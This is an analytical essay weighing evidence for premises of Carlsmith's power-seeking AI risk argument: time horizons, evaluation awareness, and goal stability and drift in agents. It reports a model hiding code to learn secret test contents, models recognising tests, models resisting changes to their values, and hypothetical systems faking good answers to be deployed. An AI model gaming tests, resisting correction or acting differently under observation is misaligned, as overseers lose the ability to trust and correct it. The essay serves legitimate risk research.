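Newer models differ from older ones in training methods and data as well as scale, and their developers have spent more on particular skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that both benchmarks rank the models identically. Epoch AI warns that release dates inflate such figures, since models made years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

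Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, adds that models are not independent draws from a population, whereas people in a psychological study roughly are. Developers design each model to improve on the last, train their models on overlapping internet text, and target benchmarks they already know. Results from forty models may therefore reflect the decisions of a few companies, which could change.

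### A general factor and a smaller agentic one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the patterns behind these correlations. The method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation. The data come from Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines 39 benchmarks, but the analysis includes only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores.

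One general factor explained about half the variance, and every benchmark had a positive weight on it. The second factor was only slightly stronger than random data would produce, and Epoch AI does not state its share of the variance. This factor's largest positive weights are on tests that require a model to act over many steps, such as doing office work, operating a computer or building a factory in the game Factorio. It has negative weights on understanding video and on very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, which is why it is called "Claudiness", and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored lowest.

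The agentic factor describes what remains after the general factor, so GPT-5's low score means that it was worse at long tasks than its general ability would suggest, or better at mathematics and video. It was not necessarily bad at long tasks. The score is still some evidence that skill at acting over many steps can vary somewhat separately from general capability. The evidence is weak, partly because Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the nearest neighbours in the data, which may make models look more alike than they are.

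Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the agentic factor as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

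In the contingent world, as in the earlier case of selection by developers and markets, planning depends on continued demand for agents. Predictions for the two worlds therefore differ only if something weakens that demand, such as a law or a series of expensive accidents.

Krakauer reports a much stronger general factor, which explains 90% of the variance among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. He also finds that the factor weakened on four of these tests, from 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four models released after September 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised. But if four models had unrelated scores on four tests, a factor would still explain around 60% of the variance on average, so the 64% is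 too uncertain to show much. None of the tests measures planning directly either.

### Longer tasks as a sign of planning

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would need. Carlsmith uses "time horizon" differently, to mean how far into the future an objective reaches.

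METR's figures have risen from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A person would need a plan to finish a 12-hour programming task, so the increase suggests that models have become better planners.

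However, a model can also complete longer tasks just by making fewer mistakes. Suppose that any mistake ruins a task, and that a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake for each minute the task would take a human. Its chance of finishing a task that takes a human n minutes is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 50% at 69 minutes. If the chance of a mistake drops to 0.1%, the model's 50% time horizon rises to 693 minutes, or about 11.5 hours, although it plans no better than before.

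*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes models' gains on it mainly to greater reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is the closest of these to planning, because the model has to notice that its last action didn't work and choose another.

The latest figures are also imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR added this notice in May 2026, along with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When METR (2026) enlarged the test suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) said that fixing a modelling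 mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. These problems make small differences between recent models hard to interpret, but they don't cast doubt on a rise from minutes to hours.

A more serious problem for measuring planning is that METR's tasks come with a clear goal and automatic scoring. Deciding what to aim for, and how to tell whether it is working, is often the harder part of a plan. METR's newer evaluations appeared in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these included longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

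AI's performance on work inside AI companies also looks weaker than its results on METR's benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was four hours. Part of this gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows the project well may be up to ten times faster. Naam's OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The comparison suggests that models still struggle when nobody has specified the task carefully, which is when they would most need to plan for themselves.

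Low scores can also mislead, because a system that processes images poorly may still plan well. METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because of this weakness.

Cheating may be better evidence of planning than success is. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In some cases the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. The model seems to have chosen an action for the information it would provide later, though it could also have learned the trick as a habit in training. METR found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

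### Whether models recognise a test

Many studies of awareness measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. They usually use the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024. One part of the dataset contains 200 prompts from evaluations and 200 from ordinary use.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used linear probes to look for a direction in each model's internal activity that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. The probes separated the two better in larger models, and they describe the relationship as a power law, meaning that awareness rises in proportion to some power of model size.

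They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the main analysis because those models behaved oddly, and cited earlier reports that Qwen had seen benchmark material in training. In the appendix, evaluation awareness does not rise with size among the Qwen models, so leaving them out makes the law look more general than the data support.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) included Qwen and tested more sizes within each family. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. The table gives some of his results. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

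| Model | Parameters | Probe score | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

Among the Qwen models, probe scores rise, fall and partly recover as size increases. Among Google's Gemma models, both measures get steadily worse with size, and the largest model barely does better than guessing. With 400 questions, luck could easily move a guessing model's score a few points either way, but it can't explain a fall from 77% to 51%.

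The two measures also give different results for which models are aware. Across all 11 models Manek tested, the correlation between probe scores and correct answers is −0.09. A forecaster's conclusion about how awareness relates to scale will therefore depend on which measure she uses.

Manek's results show that the power law isn't universal, but they don't refute it for the models Chaudhary and colleagues tested, because the two studies used different versions of Gemma and Llama. Both studies covered fairly small models that anyone can download, so we can't infer from either how often the most capable systems of 2026 recognise tests.

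### From recognising tests to understanding power

Even a perfect measure of evaluation awareness would fall well short of measuring strategic awareness. A model might separate test prompts from ordinary ones by their wording, as a spam filter sorts email, without understanding what a test is. Manek cautions that probes show what information researchers can extract from a network, not whether the network uses it. That information also concerns testing, whereas Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness concerns what would happen if a system gained or kept power.

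*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness and Carlsmith's strategic awareness as separate preconditions. A system has situational awareness if it knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. A system could have either kind of awareness without the other. For example, it might understand how control of a bank's computers would help it but fail to notice that the bank is a simulation.

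Tests that require a model to act on its knowledge come closer to measuring strategic awareness. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes 14 tasks that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model showed moderate self-knowledge when answering questions and was good at working out what other people believed. It did poorly when it had to use such knowledge while acting, for example by noticing that it could finish a task only by modifying itself. Apollo made only a modest effort to bring out the model's best performance, and GPT-4o is far behind the systems of 2026. But the result shows why question-and-answer scores can overstate strategic awareness, which requires a system to use what it knows in its plans.

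Researchers could test this directly by changing what power can achieve and checking whether an agent's plan changes too. For instance, they could give the agent one job that more computing power would speed up and another that it wouldn't. An agent that sought extra computing power only for the first job would be using a model of what power does, while one that sought it for both might just have learned a habit.

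### Changing one property without the other

Some models of similar capability differ in planning or awareness, which we wouldn't expect if scale produced the two as a fixed package. A forum post by tdko relays METR's finding that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a time horizon of 39 minutes, compared with 90 for OpenAI's o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. This surprised tdko because Gemini seemed so good otherwise. METR says its error bars have usually covered a factor of about two in each direction, so a single gap of this size could be mostly noise, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual figures.

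Evaluation awareness can also change while a model's size stays the same. Chaudhary and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates, which are formats for presenting a conversation to a model. The default template produced a substantially higher probe score than the other two. They also cite earlier work in which researchers strengthened or weakened evaluation awareness by directly adjusting a model's internal activity. Nobody measured planning in these tests, so it may have changed too.

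This counter-evidence concerns how much of each property a model has, but a conjunctive estimate depends on whether the model has enough of each. If Carlsmith's threshold for awareness is low, every leading model may pass it by a wide margin, even if their scores differ greatly.

### Whether the systems of late 2026 qualify

Planning has the strongest support of the three parts of Carlsmith's definition, partly because his standard for it is loose. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals new problems. Models that regularly do this probably meet his standard, at least on tasks someone else has specified.

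Advanced capability is harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI development at the company was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI's help, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

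Even if METR is right, a faster pace of research shows what people and AI can do together, not that AI outperforms the best researchers. The useless evaluation designs suggest that AI did not yet outperform them in at least one part of research. But a system could still qualify through its skill at hacking or persuasion.

Strategic awareness is the least certain of the APS properties. Models are trained on internet text that contains a great deal about power, and an agent that can work for hours could in principle use that information. Benchmark scores, time horizons and evaluation-awareness probes don't show whether it does. The leading systems of late 2026 are therefore plausible but unconfirmed APS systems.

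### What seeing the first premises come true does to the estimate

Premise 1 requires only that APS systems become feasible by 2070, so the estimate does not depend heavily on whether today's systems already qualify. A forecaster might think current systems fall short but, because of the trend, give premise 1 a probability of 90% and premise 2 95%. With Carlsmith's other credences, her estimate would be 8.4%.

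The table shows what happens if she becomes certain of one or both premises, and if she also changes her mind about later ones.

| What the forecaster believes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original credences | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 is certain | 7.9% |
| Premises 1 and 2 are certain | 9.9% |
| Both are certain, premise 3 rises to 55% and premise 5 to 50% | 17.0% |
| Both are certain, premise 3 falls to 20% | 4.9% |

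The later credences already assume that the first two premises are true, so learning only this is no reason to change them. But a forecaster who watches the premises come true also learns when and how they did. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, they have more than 40 years to cause a catastrophe before 2070, and people have had less time to learn how to make them safe. Both are reasons to raise the later credences. She might also find that the systems are easier to make safe than Carlsmith expected, which could cancel the whole increase.

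She may also find that 9.9% feels too low once she sees real systems that plan. If nothing about them surprises her except that they exist, she probably made the mistake Yudkowsky describes and adjusted too little for premises she had only imagined. In that case, her original estimate was also too low.

Observing these stages barely changes the overall estimate of someone whose doubts are about other stages. Treating both premises as certain would raise the product of the superforecasters' figures only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

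## Whether stable goals have risen with capability

Newer AI agents stick to an assigned goal much better than older ones. This is some evidence that goal stability has risen with capability, but much weaker evidence that the agents have lasting goals of their own.

Studies of stable goals measure at least four different things: whether a system has consistent preferences between outcomes, puts its full effort into a goal, keeps the goal throughout a long task, and resists attempts to change it. A system can do some of these without the others, and so can a person. An employee might have firm views about the office furniture but never act on them, or work hard on every assignment but willingly drop it when her boss changes his mind.

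The argument for power-seeking depends mainly on a system keeping a goal long enough to gain power and use it. Consistent preferences are not enough, because they might change tomorrow or never affect what the system does. Effort matters because a system that settles for a mediocre result has less reason to seek power. A goal may last because nobody tries to change it, so power-seeking can begin in a system that doesn't resist change. But resistance makes a failure harder to correct and gives a system a reason to behave well in training while hiding other objectives.

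### Consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They put most questions to each model ten times, and presented each pair in both orders because a model with no preference often picks "A" every time. They then assigned each outcome a utility and checked how well the utilities predicted choices that hadn't been used to calculate them.

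The predictions became more accurate as models got larger. In the largest models, circular preferences, like those behind a money pump, fell below 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

These results support the theory that capable systems become coherent, but the preferences may depend on how researchers ask about them. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that asking about the same moral choice in several ways reveals inconsistencies that a single wording hides. Mazeika and colleagues checked for this by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, changing the labels on the options and burying the questions in long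 software logs. The utilities stayed similar, but the paper shows these checks only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so we don't know whether the result holds for the other models. Some individual choices can also flip even when two sets of utilities are highly correlated.

Even a preference that survives rewording may not motivate a model's behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment that offered models outcomes they had said they preferred in return for better work on realistic tasks. Directly urging the models to do well could change the quality of their work, but the researchers concluded that coherent preferences in a choice test are not evidence that those preferences affect behaviour elsewhere. The rise in consistency may therefore not be a rise in the kind of stability that power-seeking requires.

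### Effort towards an assigned goal

A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with a score for goal-directedness:

(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result).

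Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average of 15 cm, and the model can measure blocks well enough to reach 17 cm. If its towers average 16 cm, its score is 50%. A model that measures badly can still score 100% if it does as well as its measuring allows.

They tested eight models on tasks like this one, with three to five blocks and measurements that were typically wrong by about 10%. To find out what each model could do, they gave it parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once.

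Most models did not fully use their abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Effort did not closely follow ability. For example, GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower to a given design, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the design. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that effort is a fairly general trait of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

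A model could put little effort into one goal because it is pursuing another. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. Their test covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model with a very stable preference for brevity would appear to make little effort.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that its agent was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant goal-like cues. The agent coped well with changes that left the difficulty the same.

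### Keeping a goal over a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents drift away from a goal as a task goes on. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. It then received news articles and emails from worried investors that pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, but no instruction to switch. The drift score runs from 0 to 1. If an agent normally put 80% of its budget into stocks that suited its goal, but only 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2.

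All four models drifted to some extent. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. A prompt that told the agent to ignore everything except its goal removed most of the drift.

Agents had more trouble switching goals. In another test, an agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, then recognise when to return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. Agents seem to have drifted mainly because they copied the pattern of their own earlier actions. Filling the gap after the original instruction with one long meaningless message caused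 much less drift, so distance from that instruction probably wasn't the problem. However, most of the correlations supporting the copying explanation were not statistically significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with a more explicit prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the recent models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

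However, this stability was fragile. When a recent model took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its assigned goal, it often kept departing from that goal. Some models worked out the correct goal but didn't pursue it fully. For example, they invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently in every version of the stock-trading test. Most models recovered much better in a simpler emergency-room simulation, where they had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones.

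Agents still have trouble with much longer tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes producing more than 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) still treated drift as hard to detect and correct, because it builds up gradually from actions that each look reasonable.

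### Resisting a change of goal

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which their preferences had changed. For example, a model that preferred a kayak to a horse was asked about a future in which it preferred the horse. Larger models showed a stronger tendency to dislike large reversals more than small ones. The researchers interpret this as models growing more opposed to changes in their values as they get larger.

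Part of this trend may just reflect more consistent answers from more capable models. A small model that answers almost at random will show no relationship between the size of a reversal and how much the model dislikes it, whatever its attitude to change. The questions also test only what models say they would prefer, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

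Menon and colleagues tested behaviour instead. They had an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. The table compares this test with the one in which models took over from an agent that had drifted under pressure.

| Model | After taking over from the drifting agent | After a change of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the assigned goal | Adopted the new goal |
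| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually identified the goal, but struggled to pursue it | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually identified the goal, but struggled to pursue it | Usually adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | Continued to drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued to drift | Kept pursuing the old goal |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning also kept pursuing the old goal. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had noticed the change of instructions. The models may have been inflexibly copying their earlier actions, as in the drift tests, rather than resisting the change to protect the old goal. GPT-5.1 was the best at keeping a goal and also gave it up as soon as its instructions changed, which is what customers would want.

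Arike and colleagues cite some evidence of real resistance from a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values although no prompt had told them to. This is closer to the behavior the argument for power-seeking depends on, because the models had acquired those values in training.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

If capable systems had stable but mistaken goals, we might expect their mistakes to point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

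error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose two agents should each order 100 boxes. One orders 108 half the time and 112 the other half. Its average is 110, so its squared bias is 100, its variance is 4, and its total error is 104. The other orders 92 half the time and 112 the other half. Its average is 102, so its squared bias is 4, its variance is 100, and its total error is also 104.

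The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 4% for the agent that always orders too much and 96% for the other. The first agent's errors look like those of a system pursuing the wrong target, while the second's look more like accidents.

They measured this share on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

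- **Length of reasoning:** Errors became more inconsistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But even on the same question, longer-than-usual attempts had more inconsistent errors, although they were about as accurate.
- **Task difficulty and model size:** Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent with size. On the hardest questions, they stayed equally inconsistent or became more so, though this trend was noisy.
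- **Correction:** Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as the theory predicts. Allowing models a larger reasoning budget also made errors slightly more consistent in most models.

In a separate experiment, models of different sizes were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

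Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. RobertM (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one, and that the experiments would not justify conclusions about future alignment even if the results had been the opposite. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models being tested. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but says that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

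Suppose the agent that orders 108 or 112 boxes improves and now orders 99 or 103. Its variance is still 4, but its squared bias has fallen from 100 to 1. Variance now makes up 4 of a total error of 5, so its error-incoherence has risen from 4% to 80%, even though the agent is no more erratic than before and much better at reaching its target. A rising share of inconsistent errors in larger models therefore doesn't mean that those models are worse at pursuing goals. The objection about definitions has less force against the comparison of long and short attempts at the same question, because their accuracy was similar.

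One critic asked whether he should feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of only 0.000001. The paper's co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would seem a much better position, and that he trusts simple measurements more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems. He is right that a tiny bias is good news if the test measures what people really want, but a system that gave the right answers in order to be deployed would also have a tiny bias on a test like this.

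The paper divides bias into failure to learn the training objective and a mismatch between that objective and what people intended. Its tasks had clear right answers and little mismatch. The researchers worry that where developers specify the objective badly, the mismatch will come to dominate as models improve, which would mean capable systems consistently pursuing the wrong thing.

### What explains the differences in stability

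The studies suggest three explanations, each with a different implication for the probability of stable goals given planning and awareness.

Goal stability might share a cause with planning and awareness. Larger models have more consistent preferences and newer models resist pressure better, which would fit a shared cause. In the earlier probability model with scale as a common cause, learning that planning and awareness were present raised the probability of stable goals from 50% to 89%. But newer models are also trained differently from older ones, and larger models may have more consistent preferences mainly because they reproduce patterns in the same internet text more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data explains why the preferences of different models become more alike.

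Goal stability might depend on the training method rather than on capability. This would explain why recent models from different companies behave so differently after taking over from an agent that has drifted from its goal. Suppose 70% of systems with both planning and awareness come from training that gives lasting goals to 20% of them, and the rest come from training that gives lasting goals to 80%. The probability of lasting goals, given planning and awareness, is then 38%. It would fall to 20% if every company switched to the first method, even if the systems remained just as capable.

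Goal stability might also fall as tasks get harder. For example, a system might keep its goal on 95% of day-long tasks but 40% of year-long ones, so a single conditional probability would not be enough. An estimate of catastrophe should use the probability for a task as long and difficult as taking power.

Giving newer models longer tasks can hide progress in goal stability. Suppose an old model keeps its goal on 95% of hour-long tasks and 50% of week-long tasks, while a new model keeps its goal on 99% and 80%. If people give the old model only hour-long tasks and the new one only week-long tasks, the observed rate will fall from 95% to 80%, even though the new model is better at both lengths.

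The evidence best fits a mixture of three effects. Greater capability probably helps a system keep track of an assigned goal, harder tasks make keeping track more difficult, and training affects how readily the system accepts a new goal. A forecaster should therefore raise the probability that a capable planner can finish a long job without losing its goal, but has much less reason to raise the probability that it will keep the goal after the job ends.

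This distinction matters for the earlier example with three theories, where only the coherence theory made lasting goals likely, and planning and awareness raised the probability of stable goals to 41%. If the willingness of models like GPT-5.1 to adopt new goals is half as likely under the coherence theory as under the other two, that probability falls to 32%. If she instead considers only the stated opposition to changes in values, and thinks it twice as likely under the coherence theory as under the others, the probability rises from 41% to 53%. Probably neither finding deserves that much weight, because the first concerns goals from a prompt and the second concerns answers to hypothetical questions.

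### Assigned goals and unintended goals

The studies by Everitt, Arike and Menon tested only goals that researchers had assigned in a prompt, and Arike and colleagues say they didn't investigate goals that models acquire in training. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, whereas an agent that reliably minimises emissions because its instructions say so is doing what people asked.

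The ability to keep an assigned goal is still relevant, because a system probably needs much the same ability to keep an unintended one. Menon and colleagues warn that current agents' trouble sticking to goals limits the risk from deception, and that better agents may not have this trouble. Suppose a forecaster gives a capable planner a 20% chance of acquiring an unintended goal and, if it does, a 50% chance of keeping it long enough to be dangerous. The probability of both is 10%. If the drift studies persuade her to raise the 50% to 90%, the combined probability rises to 18%. But if the training that makes agents follow instructions also halves their chance of acquiring an unintended goal, it falls to 9%.

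Drifting from an assigned goal can be a sign that a system has a different, stable goal. Arike and colleagues found that emails were most effective at drawing an agent away from its assigned goal when they appealed to its training to be helpful, harmless and honest. The capable models that abandoned profit for the environment may have been easy to distract, or they may have had a lasting preference for protecting the environment. The researchers couldn't tell which. Finding out would require training a model to pursue a goal, assigning it a series of unrelated jobs, and checking whether it still pursued the goal when none of those jobs called for it.
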